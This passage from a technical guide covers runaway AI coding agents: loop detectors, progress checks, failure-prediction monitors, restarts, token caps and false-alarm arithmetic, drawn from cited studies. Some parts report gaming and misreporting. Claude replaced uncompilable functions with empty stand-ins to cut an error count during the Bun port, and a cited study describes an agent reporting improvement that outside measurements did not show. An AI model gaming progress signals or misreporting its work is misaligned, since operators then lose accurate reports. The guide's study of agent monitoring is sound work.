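SandyTao520 gave the checking model the original request and told it to compare file names, line numbers and content. The first check moved from turn 30 to turn 40, and the default interval between checks rose from 3 turns to 10. In a 200-turn run, these changes cut the number of checks from 57 to 17. If each check read 40,000 tokens at the uncached Claude Opus 5.5 price, the total would fall from $9.12, which is nearly the cost of the whole 200-step example with caching, to $2.72. But a loop that the counting rules miss can run longer before the next check.

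A later change, aishaneeshah's *feat(loop-reduction): implement iterative loop detection and model feedback*, limited the damage from a false alarm by sending the model a warning at the first alarm and ending the turn only at the second.

Cursor's users describe similar problems. A reply to the Cursor forum post *Connectivity issues abruptly break running streams of changes* acknowledges that loop detection can trigger wrongly during long tasks with many changes. In *How to disable loop detection?*, another user reports that Cursor stopped an agent playing a game from ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test. Pressing the same key many times is normal in such games, so a detector would have to compare the screen after each move.

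These reports show that real users encounter false alarms, but not how often. The Gemini CLI changes include software tests but no error rates from real runs.

### Do loops cause failure?

*TIDE* (2026) defines loops by what happens in the agent's environment. A cycle is a path that returns to an earlier state without visiting any other state twice, and a single action that changes nothing also counts as a cycle. A cycle becomes a loop when the agent immediately repeats it with the same actions. The loop ratio is the share of all actions in the run that belong to these repeats.

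Suppose an agent walks into a wall five times in a row during a run of 20 actions. The first attempt is a cycle, which may have taught the agent something. The other four are loops, so the loop ratio is 4/20, or 20%. It is sensible not to count the first return as a loop, because an agent often has to back out of a dead end. But the harness must be able to observe the state, which is easy in a puzzle, feasible for a folder of code, and much harder for a website whose data is on someone else's server.

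*TIDE* found large differences between models in five text-based environments. The small model Mistral-7B had a loop ratio of 63.3% in FrozenLake, a grid puzzle, while Gemini 2.5 Pro stayed at or below 0.2% in all five. This supports OpenClaw's advice that strong models rarely need the detector, at least on short tasks. Larger models from the same family usually looped less, but in FrozenLake the 30-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 had a ratio of 37.7%, compared with 32.0% for the 4-billion version.

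Agents also did worse on runs that contained loops. *TIDE* scores agents from 0 to 100 on how many tasks they solve and how soon. On OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop computer tasks, the agent UI-TARS-72B scored 5.3 on runs with loops and 26.3 on runs without them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 6.9 with loops and 9.0 without. Part of the gap comes from the scoring method, because loops use up steps and later solutions score lower. Hard tasks could also cause both the loops and the failures.

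In *Probing an Embodied LLM*, Zenkri and Brock (2026) studied a mechanical puzzle with four movable parts that can block each other. They counted a loop whenever a sequence of at least three actions occurred twice in a trial of up to 20 actions. Over 210 simulated trials with GPT-4o, loops and success had a correlation of −0.69, where −1 is a perfect inverse relationship.

That definition makes loops likely in any long trial. If an agent chose among the four parts at random, about three-quarters of 20-action trials would contain such a repeat, compared with about a fifth of 10-action trials. A trial ends when the agent solves the puzzle, so successful trials have less room for repetition. The correlation may therefore partly reflect trial length.

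Zenkri and Brock also changed what the agent saw, which gives better evidence about causes. When they reported the opposite of an action's true outcome 40% of the time, the success rate rose from 23.3% to about 66%, and the share of trials with loops fell by about a quarter from roughly 80%. They suggest that the false reports broke up repetitive behaviour, but call this mechanism plausible, not proven. Even if they are right, the agents succeeded because they carried on and tried something else, which a halt would have prevented.

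Even when loops are strongly linked with failure, halting every looping run can lose more than it saves. Suppose 300 of 1,000 runs contain a loop, and 270 of those (90%) would eventually fail, compared with 210 of the other 700 (30%). If halting each looping run saves $2, the operator saves $600 but loses 30 successes, so halting is worthwhile only if a success is worth less than $20. To make that decision, the operator needs to know how many flagged runs would have recovered and what the rest of each run would have cost, which a correlation between loops and failure doesn't show.

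### What happened when a harness intervened

*CANDID* (Lee and Choi, 2026) tested a detector that changes the agent's next action instead of halting the run. The agents were small open models that operate a computer through screenshots, mouse clicks and typing. The detector compares each proposed action with the previous five and flags the third click within 80 pixels of the same point, the third identical text or key press, or the third scroll or wait. It also flags identical replies and cycles of two to four actions.

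When a rule raises an alarm, the harness prompts the same model to check whether the agent is stuck. The prompt doesn't mention which rule tripped, so as not to influence the answer. The harness intervenes only if the model confirms the loop. It then samples four possible next actions, removes those that would continue the loop, and carries out one of the rest. If none remains, the agent goes ahead with its original action.

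On 361 OSWorld tasks with a 50-step limit, this raised the success rate of Qwen3-VL-8B from 32.8% to 34.8%. A larger model, Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B, rose from 35.3% to 38.8%, but Lee and Choi also gave it a check against finishing too early, so not all of that gain comes from loop detection. For the larger model, the two controls together increased input tokens by 19% and running time by 10%.

When Lee and Choi lowered the limit from three repeats to two, the smaller model's success rate fell to 33.0%, almost the same as with no detector. Limits of four and five did about as well as three. They suggest that the lower limit interrupted legitimate repeats, but the drop was less than two percentage points and results varied by about one point between trials, so the evidence is weak at best.

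Near-matching had no clear benefit either. The highest success rate in these tests, 36.9%, came from counting clicks as repeats only when they were on exactly the same point, although Lee and Choi attribute this to chance.

Lee and Choi let looping agents continue, so their results don't measure false halts directly, but the results for the larger model allow a rough estimate. That model had a confirmed loop in 192 tasks, and 34 of those tasks eventually succeeded. A harness that halted at the first confirmed loop would have lost all 34, or about a quarter of the roughly 140 tasks the agent solves in an average run.

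Loop recovery changed at least one action in 26 of the 34 tasks, and some of those 26 successes may have depended on the change. It changed nothing in the other eight, so the agent would probably have succeeded without it. Between 8 and 34 halts would therefore have been false, compared with 158 halts of runs that failed anyway, so 4% to 18% of all halts would have been mistakes.

These figures come from small models on desktop tasks, and a stronger model might recover from its loops more often. Operators can measure the recovery rate on their own tasks by recording alarms without acting on them and counting how many flagged runs succeed. OpenRouter offers this as its "observe" setting. Each run still needs a spend cap during the trial. Operators should count runs that reach the cap separately, since it is unknown whether they would have recovered.

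## Judge whether a run that is not repeating is still making progress

A repetition detector never catches an agent that opens a different file at every step or keeps rewriting the same function in new ways. To catch such runs, the harness has to check whether the task is getting closer to completion. It can look for concrete gains or use a monitor trained on past runs to predict whether this one will fail.

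### Gains the harness can check

*Agent Status Protocol (ASP)* (2026), a specification for how agents report their state, distinguishes an agent that is running from one whose work is advancing. Part of an agent's program can keep sending healthy signals after its main loop has stopped. The specification therefore adds a counter that rises with every completed step of work, and recommends choosing how long the counter can stay unchanged before an agent counts as stalled separately for each agent and type of task. But a single model call raises the counter, so an agent that rewords a search forty times raises it at least forty times. The counter can reveal a program that hangs, but the harness needs signals tied to the result of the task to find a runaway agent.

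For a coding agent, the clearest signal is a test that passes for the first time. The harness should count each test only once per run:

```python
new = passing_now - run.ever_passed
if new:
    run.last_gain = step
run.ever_passed |= passing_now
```

In the alternating loop described earlier, each edit fixes one test and breaks another, so a rule that compared only the latest two test runs would count progress every time. The code above counts no further progress after the loop's first cycle. However, it also misses progress in work that takes longer to show results, such as a reorganisation of the code that breaks many tests before it fixes any.

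Tests that the agent chose or wrote itself are weaker evidence. In *Done, But Still Working*, Yang, Xue and colleagues (2026) replayed about 6,000 runs of eight open models on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues. They scored the agents' patches (code changes) with the benchmark's hidden tests, which the agents never see. In about 30% of the runs where the agent's own tests passed, the hidden tests failed. Choosing the right tests helped only a little. When Qwen3.6-27B ran the file or module that holds the hidden tests, 28% of its patches were still wrong.

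When a task consists of many similar items, the harness can count the completed ones. In the accounting case, the number of reconciled records would have stopped rising at the corrupted field while the paid calls continued. The same count helps the harness avoid stopping legitimate batch work, because an agent that adds a header to twenty files completes twenty items.

The harness has to verify each item itself, for example by checking that the record balances. *Monitor Accuracy Isn't the Answer* (Jain and Vedam, 2026) cites work in which an agent reported improvement while outside measurements showed none. Even a verified count can mislead if the agent does the easy items first and then gets stuck on the one that matters.

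New information is the weakest of these signals. The harness can use the signatures from the previous section to check whether an observation has appeared before. But any unread file counts as new even if it is irrelevant, and a large code base can have enough unread files to last thousands of steps.

Halting an agent because it has only been reading would still be a mistake. In *Termination Lag*, Cim, Topcu and Kandemir (2026) recorded the code after every step of their agents' runs and later scored each version with the hidden tests. When Qwen3-Coder reached a correct patch on SWE-bench Verified, its median first edit came at step 30, and in 82% of these runs that edit was already correct. A count of passing tests would typically have shown no progress until the first edit completed the task. A rule that halted agents after 25 steps without an edit would have stopped at least half of these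 runs. The right allowance also differs between models. The median first edit came at step 9 for GPT-6 Luna and at step 45 for Laguna-XS.2 on a multilingual benchmark.

*Online Monitoring and Corrective Steering of Programming Agents* (2026) describes a monitor, LivePlan, which flags agents that spend many steps on navigation, reproducing a bug, patching or validation, but classes these flags as non-blocking. It classes a problem as blocking only when an agent skips a phase, for example by submitting a patch without testing it, or oscillates without meaningful progress.

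The harness can also check whether the agent's changes survive. In *Coherence Collapse*, Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied 914 failed runs in which the coding agent SWE-agent edited the right functions but produced a wrong patch. In 39.7% of them, the agent reached the right code and then lost its progress. Most of these runs contained at least three edits to a file that needed fixing, none of which lasted to the end. In five runs, the agent wrote exactly the reference solution and later destroyed it. When Kim and colleagues resubmitted those five intermediate patches, all passed.

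A live harness can't determine which file needs fixing, but it can detect when three successive edits to one file are no longer there. That is a reason to issue a warning but a poor reason to halt the run, because Kim and colleagues classified only failures, and a successful agent may also discard several attempts before it finds the fix. An edit that remains in the file may still be wrong. In about a third of the 914 failures, the agent put wrong code in the right place and submitted it.

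Since each signal misses some real progress, a harness can keep one stall counter and reset it whenever any signal shows a gain. The harness should limit resets for new information, say to 40 steps' worth, or an agent could read unrelated files until it reached its spend cap.

### How a monitor can look accurate by recognising hard tasks

Researchers who train monitors to predict failure usually report the AUC, short for "area under the curve". This is the probability that the monitor gives a randomly chosen failed run a higher risk score than a randomly chosen successful run, with a tie counting as half. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect monitor scores 1.

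Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction*, show how this number can mislead. An agent tried two issues from the Django project ten times each. It solved the easy one nine times and the hard one once. Now imagine a monitor that never looks at a run and scores each one by its task's failure rate, 10% or 90%. Ten runs succeeded and ten failed, which makes 100 pairs:

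| Failed run from | Successful run from | Pairs | Monitor's ranking | Credit |
|---|---|---:|---|---:|
| Hard task | Easy task | 81 | Right | 81 |
| Easy task | Easy task | 9 | Tie | 4.5 |
| Hard task | Hard task | 9 | Tie | 4.5 |
| Easy task | Hard task | 1 | Wrong | 0 |

The AUC is 90/100, or 0.90, even though the monitor cannot predict which attempts at either task will fail. Comparing only attempts at the same task would give an AUC of exactly 0.50.

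Large benchmarks make this worse, because nearly all the pairs come from different tasks. In the collections that Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues analysed, more than 99.93% of pairs compared different tasks or different models. On 80,036 SWE-agent runs, scoring each run by the failure rate of its task and model gave an AUC of 0.945. The AUCs reported for published monitors range from 0.85 to 0.94.

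Knowing that a task is hard is mostly useful before the run starts, when the operator can still choose a stronger model or skip the task at no cost. Stopping a run to try again makes sense only if the current attempt is worse than a fresh one would be. Researchers test for this with a within-task AUC, which compares successful attempts only with failed attempts by the same model at the same task.

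Developers should also test a monitor at a fixed step. Some researchers test at a percentage of each run's length, such as 25%, but a live harness can't locate that point because the run hasn't ended. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues rebuilt one published monitor and found that it scored 0.63 at the 25% mark but 0.57 at a fixed turn where it had about as much of the run to read.

### The case for stopping likely failures

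In *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart*, Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2026) built a monitor for coding agents called FailFast. It is a small language model (0.6 billion parameters) that reads the issue and the agent's last eight steps. Its training data included the outcome of each run and the share of the issue's tests that passed after each edit, so it learned to estimate progress without access to those tests. It raises no alarm in the first 20 steps because its scores are too noisy that early.

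The researchers set the alarm threshold to meet a target false-positive rate, the share of otherwise successful runs that the monitor stops. At a target of 5%, FailFast saved 14.6% to 20.4% of tokens across four models, three of which were not used to train it.

FailFast saved the most tokens with Qwen3.6-27B. Without a monitor, this model solved 333 of its 500 test runs, which covered 100 tasks five times each. FailFast stopped 67 runs, of which 51 would have failed anyway and 16 would have succeeded. The success rate fell from 66.6% to 63.4% and token use fell by 20.4%, or about 16% per solved run. A control that used only the number of steps saved 11.4% at the same target, so more than half of the saving was possible without reading the run.

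Wang and colleagues then tried restarting the stopped runs instead of abandoning them. They raised the target to 25%, because the stricter setting stops too few runs for restarts to matter. A cold restart begins the task again with nothing from the earlier attempt. Their method, RestartSmart, also begins a new conversation, but offers the agent the earlier edits as an overlay that it can inspect, apply or discard. The harness lets the old run continue briefly after the alarm to avoid saving a half-finished edit.

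At this setting the monitor interrupted 194 of the 500 runs. Converted from percentages to runs, the results were:

| Runs | Restart with earlier edits | Cold restart |
|---|---:|---:|
| Lost, out of 80 that would have succeeded | 7 | 22 |
| Rescued, out of 114 that would have failed | 33 | 23 |
| Net change in solved runs | +26 | +1 |
| Success rate (66.6% without restarts) | 71.8% | 66.8% |
| Extra tokens | 43.8% | 18.2% |

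Keeping the edits helped in both cases, but it mainly reduced the harm from false alarms, because an agent that was on the right path could pick up its own work and finish. Each extra solved run used as many tokens as about eight ordinary runs. The token saving and the higher success rate come from different settings, so an operator can't get both at once.

### The case that early behaviour reveals little

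In *Continue or Restart?* (2026), Srinivasan, Li and colleagues looked for early signs of failure in 147,002 recorded runs by four combinations of model and harness. They tried counts of the agent's actions, numerical representations of the text, models trained only on differences between attempts at the same task, and an adapted version of FailFast.

After 20,000 tokens, the within-task AUC was about 0.50, no better than guessing. This count includes each token of the transcript only once, so the example agent from earlier sections would reach 20,000 after only five steps. Even so, by that point in the largest collection, agents in 87.5% of the runs still active had run a test, and agents in 32.8% had edited code.

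A faint signal appeared in that collection later in the run. The within-task AUC rose to 0.54 at 40,000 tokens and 0.56 at 60,000, when only 23% of the runs were still going. The other three combinations were still at chance at 40,000 tokens.

The researchers then simulated cold restarts. They stopped a recorded run at 20,000 tokens, replaced it with another recorded attempt at the same task, and made both share one token cap. They tried four caps and seven alarm thresholds, and also restarted the same number of runs at random. In 216 of the 224 settings, letting the original run continue was better, meaning that it solved more tasks without using more tokens, or used fewer tokens without solving fewer tasks. Seven other settings were ties, and in the last a restart gained less than 0.01 percentage points.

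In one typical case with a cap of 75,000 tokens, SWE-agent with Qwen3.5 solved 28.7% of tasks without restarts and 20.7% when the monitor restarted half of the active runs. Restarting also used slightly more tokens, because the new attempt had to explore the code again.

The count of 216 somewhat overstates the evidence. Half of the settings used caps of 30,000 or 50,000 tokens, which left only 10,000 or 30,000 for the second attempt. At least 91% of runs need more than that, so restarting could hardly have won in those settings. With the two larger caps, restarting had a fair chance, and continuing still won in 111 of 112 settings.

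### How far the two results conflict

The two studies mostly agree on cold restarts. Wang and colleagues gained one solved run in 500 from them but used 18.2% more tokens. Srinivasan and colleagues found a loss, which is unsurprising because their second attempts had only the remaining budget, while Wang and colleagues gave each restart a fresh one. Srinivasan and colleagues did not test restarts that keep earlier edits, but they cite the gain from such restarts as a reason to preserve an agent's work.

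FailFast also checks a run repeatedly, starting after 20 steps, whereas the adapted version checked each run once, at 20,000 tokens, and was trained without the test results after each edit. The original may therefore find a signal that the adapted version could not.

The remaining disagreement is over whether FailFast detects bad attempts or hard tasks. Wang and colleagues' cold restarts offer a rough test. If the monitor had picked out unusually bad attempts, fresh attempts at the same tasks should have done clearly better. At the 25% setting, 80 of the 194 interrupted runs would have succeeded if left alone, and 81 of the cold restarts that replaced them succeeded. At the 10% setting, the figures were 33 and 36 out of 109. On this evidence, FailFast mostly found tasks on which Qwen3.6-27B often fails, which fits what Srinivasan and colleagues saw.

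Giving up on a task that the model will probably fail still saves tokens and money, whatever the reason for the failure. Watching the run may be a reasonable way to discover that a task is hard, because the description often doesn't show it. In the largest collection, Srinivasan and colleagues could rank runs across tasks with an AUC of only 0.57 from simple features of the issue text, and 0.61 once they added the first 20,000 tokens of behaviour. But a second attempt at a hard task will probably fail too, which weakens the case for restarting.

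Jain and Vedam put numbers on this point. Suppose half of 100 runs would succeed, and a monitor raises an alarm on 90% of the failures and 10% of the successes. It is right 90% of the time. The harness restarts 45 runs that would have failed and 5 that would have succeeded, so if each restart succeeds with probability *p*, the change in solved runs is

45*p* − 5(1 − *p*) = 50*p* − 5.

If restarts never succeed, the operator loses 5 solved runs. If they succeed with probability *p* = 0.1, nothing changes, and at *p* = 0.8 the operator gains 35. The monitor is equally accurate in all three cases. A monitor that mostly recognises hard tasks triggers restarts where *p* is low and restarting helps least.

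Monitors may improve, but strong agents seem to be the hardest to judge. Across 17 models, Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues found a within-task AUC of 0.83 for the weakest and below 0.50 for the two strongest. They also simulated monitors of different quality that could stop runs after five turns and give the saved tokens to other attempts. On one collection of coding runs, stopping became worthwhile at a within-task AUC of 0.84 to 0.93, depending on the budget. The early monitors they tested reached 0.50 to 0.55, far below these thresholds, though the thresholds would differ on other tasks.

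A limit on run length can't replace a good monitor, because a limit that suits one model can sharply lower another's success rate. Jain and Vedam tested a restart after 16 of 30 model calls on seven software issues. With GPT-5.6 Luna, which solved most issues early, the success rate rose by 2.3 percentage points. They found a similar gain in a later analysis and traced it to a single failed attempt. With DeepSeek, which often succeeded after call 16, the same limit cut the success rate by 42 percentage points.

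### Runs that continue after the work is done

A harness can save money with much less risk if it stops agents that have already succeeded. Cim and colleagues call the steps between the first correct patch and the end of the run "termination lag". In their core settings, the median successful run spent 35% to 60% of its steps this way:

| Model and version of SWE-bench | First correct patch (median step) | End of run (median step) | Median share of steps after the correct patch | Correct patch broken at the end |
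|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen3-Coder, Verified | 30 | 48 | 35% | 1% |
| Qwen3-Coder, Multilingual | 34 | 54 | 37% | 8% |
| Laguna-XS.2, Verified | 38 | 95 | 60% | 5% |
| Laguna-XS.2, Multilingual | 50 | 108 | 54% | 8% |

The last column covers every run that reached a correct patch at any point, while the other columns cover only runs that ended with one. Commercial models showed the same pattern, with medians of 54% for Claude Haiku 5.5 and 36% for GPT-6 Luna on SWE-bench Verified. These late steps also cost more than earlier ones, because the prompt had grown by a further 28% to 78% by the end of the run.

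The 35% to 60% is an upper limit on the steps that stopping at the right moment could save in successful runs, and no live control could save all of them. Cim and colleagues identified the first correct patch with the benchmark's hidden tests, which neither the agent nor the harness can see. Verification made up 48% to 63% of the extra steps, and an agent uses some of it to find out whether its patch works. The measure also leaves out improvements that the hidden tests don't cover.

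Yang and colleagues tested rules that a harness can apply, because they use only the agent's own tests. One rule submits the patch the first time those tests pass. A more careful one waits until they have passed twice on the same patch. Since both rules only cut a run short, the researchers could work out from recorded runs what each would have submitted and what it would have cost:

| Agent | Rule | Cost saved | Change in success rate (percentage points) |
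|---|---|---:|---:|
| Qwen3.6-27B in mini-SWE-agent | First pass | 24–31% | Up to 3.9 lost |
| Qwen3.6-27B in mini-SWE-agent | Two passes | 22.8% | −1.0 |
| Qwen3.6-27B in SWE-agent | First pass | 59.9% | −5.4 |
| Qwen3.6-27B in SWE-agent | Two passes | 54.2% | −2.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash in mini-SWE-agent | First pass | 19.0% | +1.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash in mini-SWE-agent | Two passes | 13.5% | +0.9 |

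The 1.0-point loss amounts to about four of 386 runs. Yang and colleagues decided in advance to call the rule safe only if they could rule out a loss of more than 2 points, and they could not.

Waiting for the second pass gave up a small part of the saving and avoided about half of the loss in SWE-agent. The same model lost more there than in mini-SWE-agent because SWE-agent kept changing its code. Yang and colleagues split the loss into three factors: the share of runs that the rule stops, the share of those in which the patch would have changed later, and the net share of such changes that repair the patch. For SWE-agent with the two-pass rule, this gives

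0.88 × 0.40 × 0.08 = 0.028,

or 2.8 points. In mini-SWE-agent the patch changed later in only 10% of stopped runs. DeepSeek's later changes broke more patches than they repaired, which is why stopping it early helped. An operator can measure the first two factors on ordinary runs, and needs a reliable outside check only for the third.

The 30% of runs in which the agent's own tests passed a wrong patch did less damage than one might expect, because most of those agents would never have found the mistake. In mini-SWE-agent, the agent later fixed a wrong patch in only 2% to 6% of the runs whose tests had passed. The figure was 7% to 9% in SWE-agent, so continuing to work after the tests passed was more often worthwhile there.

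Asking the agent whether it had finished did not work. At the first passing test, Qwen3.6-27B chose to submit in only 6% to 7% of 439 cases, although most of the patches it declined to submit already passed the hidden tests. A separate copy of the model, given only the issue, the patch and the test result, saved 14.0% of the cost. On the same runs, the two-pass rule saved 20.8% with the same half-point loss. It worked better to fine-tune the model on its own runs, cut off where the two-pass rule would have stopped them. The fine-tuned model saved 30% on new tasks with an average loss of 1.2 points, though the researchers could not rule out a larger loss there either.

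Saving every patch that passes the agent's own tests uses few resources and protects against later damage, but those tests limit how much can be recovered. Yang and colleagues let runs finish, then restored the last passing patch if the agent had changed it without another pass. This raised the success rate by at most 0.4 points.

All these rules work only if the agent runs recognisable tests. Such tests passed in at most 6% of runs with Qwen3-Coder, Gemma 4 and GLM-4.7-Flash, so the rules almost never stopped those models. Qwen3-Coder mostly checked its work with its own scripts. Yang and colleagues also tried counting any script that ran without an error as a pass. This saved 12.2% for one Gemma model and slightly raised its success rate, but it lowered Qwen3.6-27B's success rate by 8.7 points when runs were stopped after one pass and by 5.7 points when they were stopped after two.

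## Set thresholds that let long legitimate tasks finish

Every cap and detector needs a threshold, and one set too low stops work that would have succeeded. Some legitimate jobs now cost more than any of the documented runaways, so common sense about what looks excessive is unreliable.

### How large a legitimate job can be

In May 2026 the creator of Bun, a program that runs JavaScript code, used agents to translate it from the programming language Zig into Rust. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how up to 64 copies of Claude at a time ported about 535,000 lines in 11 days. They read 5.9 billion uncached and 72 billion cached input tokens and wrote 690 million output tokens, which would cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices. Sumner works for Anthropic, which owns Bun, so the actual bill may have been different.

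GitHub rewrote the software that runs its Copilot agent as more than 800,000 lines of Rust, and Toub (2026) gives a first-hand account in *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot*. The work took about 14.5 weeks, according to *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration* (Jovanović, 2026). *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026) puts the cost at around $120,000 in tokens plus roughly three weeks of Toub's own time.

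| Job | Cost | Duration | Average per hour |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Port of Bun | About $165,000 | 11 days | $625 |
| GitHub's port | About $120,000 | 14.5 weeks | $49 |
| Accounting agent (runaway) | About $50,000 | Under an hour | Over $50,000 |
| DN42 scan (runaway) | $6,531 | About a day | $270 |
| Claude Code compression loop (runaway) | $235 | 4 days | $2.50 |

No spending total or hourly rate separates the legitimate jobs from the runaway ones. The port of Bun cost more than twice as much per hour as the DN42 agent, and a limit of $5,000 a day would have stopped the port about eight hours into an average day.

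But neither port was a single run. GitHub's team ported one component at a time, and InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026) counts 128 pull requests (proposed code changes), or about $940 each. A cap of $5,000 per pull request would have allowed five times the average and still limited one stuck agent to about 4% of the total bill. A few of the harder components might have needed a higher cap. Sumner divided the port of Bun into about 50 automated workflows, most of which worked through a list of source files, compiler errors or failing tests. An operator can set a tight cap on each item in such a list and give the whole project a much larger budget.

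The lists also showed whether the work was progressing. One workflow started with about 16,000 compiler errors, and in another phase the number of failing test files fell from 972 to 23 in two days. The error count was misleading at first because Claude replaced some functions that did not compile with empty stand-ins, which removed errors without porting anything. Sumner fixed this by changing the review agents' instructions.

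The amount of activity would have been a worse signal. The agents saved 695 changes in their busiest hour on 6 May, but only 55 in all of 10 May. A detector that used the busiest hour as its baseline would have halted the project four days before it succeeded.

Sumner monitored the workflows for most of the 11 days and intervened repeatedly. The port is therefore good evidence that a huge bill can be legitimate, but it gives little reason to think such a job can run unattended.

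### How much a larger budget helps

A cap wastes no useful work if it stops only runs that would have failed anyway. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, measured how often models succeed when they get more tokens. The researchers, most of them at the UK AI Security Institute, gave six models far larger budgets than published tests usually allow. They compressed a run's history when it passed 130,000 tokens and let models submit new answers after their first. Each model tried each task ten times, five with feedback on whether its answers were correct and five without.

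| Benchmark | Typical published budget (upper end) | Budget in the study | Average gain (percentage points) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| SWE-Bench Pro (software issues) | 16 million tokens | 30 million | 0.3 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
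| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

Capping SWE-Bench Pro runs at 16 million tokens would lose almost nothing, while capping FrontierMath runs at 1 million would lose roughly one task in nine. The FrontierMath figure is rough because the study used only twelve of the benchmark's problems and the gain varied widely between models. Even so, a single token cap for every kind of task would either waste tokens or stop tasks that could have succeeded.

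The small gain on SWE-Bench Pro doesn't justify a low cap. The 16 million tokens correspond to 250 turns, while some published tests stop at 50 turns, or about 473,000 tokens. The study doesn't report how much a model gains between 50 and 250 turns. The TerminalBench figure is small partly because the budget grew by only a third, and all six models were still improving when it ran out. On a separate set of hacking exercises, all ten models tested were also still improving when they reached their budget of 50 million tokens.

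Splitting a token budget across several short runs can solve more tasks than one long run, but only if the budget is large enough. McFadyen and colleagues compared a single run with ten runs that shared the same total budget, and counted a success if any of the ten solved the task. On SWE-Bench Pro, the single run solved more tasks until the total reached 23 to 30 million tokens, or about 2.3 to 3 million per short run. On Humanity's Last Exam, where the model answers questions without tools, the ten short runs did better from a total of about 219,000 tokens. An operator gets this benefit only by recognising which of the ten answers is right.

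Newer models in the study usually gained more from large budgets, because they could solve harder tasks. On tasks they could already solve, they often used fewer tokens than older models. A cap that suited last year's model may be needlessly high for routine work and too low for the hard tasks that newer models can now solve.

### A guard against repeated answers

With millions of tokens available, a model can submit the same wrong answer again and again. McFadyen and colleagues used a repetition guard to end such runs. The guard counts how many submissions the model makes in a row without using another tool. From the third submission onward, a small model, GPT-4o-mini, checks whether the answers mean the same thing. If they do, the harness ends the run. For FrontierMath, tool calls between submissions don't reset the count, because the model may calculate for a long time before each answer.

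When the model received feedback, a correct answer ended the run at once, so the guard could stop only runs that had not yet succeeded:

| Benchmark | Solved | Ended by the guard | Budget ran out |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| FrontierMath | 64.7% | 30.3% | 5.0% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 49.5% | 46.2% | 4.2% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 68.7% | 31.0% | 0.3% |
| TerminalBench | 65.8% | 21.0% | 13.2% |

On SWE-Bench Pro, the guard ended 99% of the unsolved runs before they used up their 30 million tokens. A generous cap can be affordable when a narrow detector ends most of the hopeless runs, because the cap is then needed only for the rest.

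On Humanity's Last Exam, models needed 12 or 13 submissions to get 90% of their total gain from trying again. A plain limit of three submissions would have stopped much of this work, so it was important that the guard compared the meaning of the answers and let a model continue as long as they differed.

Without feedback, the guard ended at least 92% of runs on every benchmark except TerminalBench. Many of those runs had already found the right answer, and the model was resubmitting it because the harness kept prompting for another attempt. So a halt doesn't by itself mean the run failed. The researchers didn't let halted runs continue, so nobody knows how many would have found a new answer. They also warn that the judging model may be stricter in some subjects than in others.

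### Most alarms are false when runaways are rare

Suppose an operator runs 1,000 agents and 2% of them run away. A detector catches 90% of the runaways and wrongly halts 3% of the healthy runs.

| | Runaway | Healthy | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Halted | 18 | 29 | 47 |
| Allowed to continue | 2 | 951 | 953 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

Only 18 of the 47 halts (38%) are correct. The detector classifies most healthy runs and most runaways correctly, but healthy runs outnumber runaways 49 to 1, so a small error rate on healthy runs causes more halts than the runaways do.

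The share of halts that are correct depends heavily on how common runaways are. If 10% of runs were runaways, 77% of the same detector's halts would be correct. If only 0.5% were, 13% would be. A detector that performed well in a test where half of the runs were loops can therefore halt mostly legitimate runs in ordinary use, even if its error rates stay the same.

Halving the detector's false alarms would raise the share of its halts that are correct from 38% to 55%. Catching all 20 runaways would raise it only to 40%.

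Requiring two detectors to agree before stopping an agent reduces false alarms further. If two such detectors made mistakes independently, they would halt about 16 runaways and only one healthy run. But real detectors are rarely independent. An agent with a legitimate task of adding a header to hundreds of files might trip both a rule that counts similar edits and a model that looks for repetitive work. Combining a repetition rule with a check of the task's progress should work better, because the two measure different things.

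### False alarms add up over a long run

A detector that runs after every step gets many chances to be wrong. If each check of a healthy run has a probability *q* of raising a false alarm, and the checks are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in *n* steps is

1 − (1 − *q*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

With *q* = 0.1%, this gives:

| Steps in the run | Healthy runs halted |
|---:|---:|
| 50 | 5% |
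| 200 | 18% |
| 500 | 39% |
| 2,000 | 86% |

A developer who tested this detector on 50-step tasks would probably be satisfied with it, but it would halt most of the longest jobs, which are often the most valuable. Keeping false halts to 1% of 500-step tasks would require no more than about one false alarm per 50,000 checks.

Checks on the same run are usually not independent, because consecutive checks examine many of the same steps. Suppose 1,000 healthy runs of 500 steps produce 500 false alarms, which is again 0.1% per check. If the alarms come in clusters of ten, each within a single run, they affect only 50 runs, or 5%, instead of the 39% given by the formula. Because the formula can greatly overstate the false-halt rate, it is safer to count how many complete healthy runs would have been halted, separately for short and long runs, than to calculate the rate from a per-step figure.

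Checking less often also reduces false halts. With a check every ten steps, a 500-step run has 50 checks, and the share of legitimate runs halted by mistake falls from 39% to 5%, assuming false alarms are independent. A loop may then run for up to nine extra steps, which would cost about 48 cents with caching at step 100 of the earlier 200-step example.

### When a halt is worth the risk

Halting a run when the alarm sounds can be worthwhile even if most alarms are false, provided that runaways are expensive and false halts do little harm. Let *p* be the probability that a run is a runaway after an alarm, *F* the loss from a false halt, such as the cost of repeating the work and the harm from a late result, and *R* the spending avoided by halting a real runaway.

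Halting loses *F* if the run was healthy, so its expected loss is (1 − *p*)*F*. Continuing loses *R* if the run is a runaway, so its expected loss is *pR*. Halting is better when

*pR* > (1 − *p*)*F*,

which rearranges to

*p* > *F*/(*F* + *R*).

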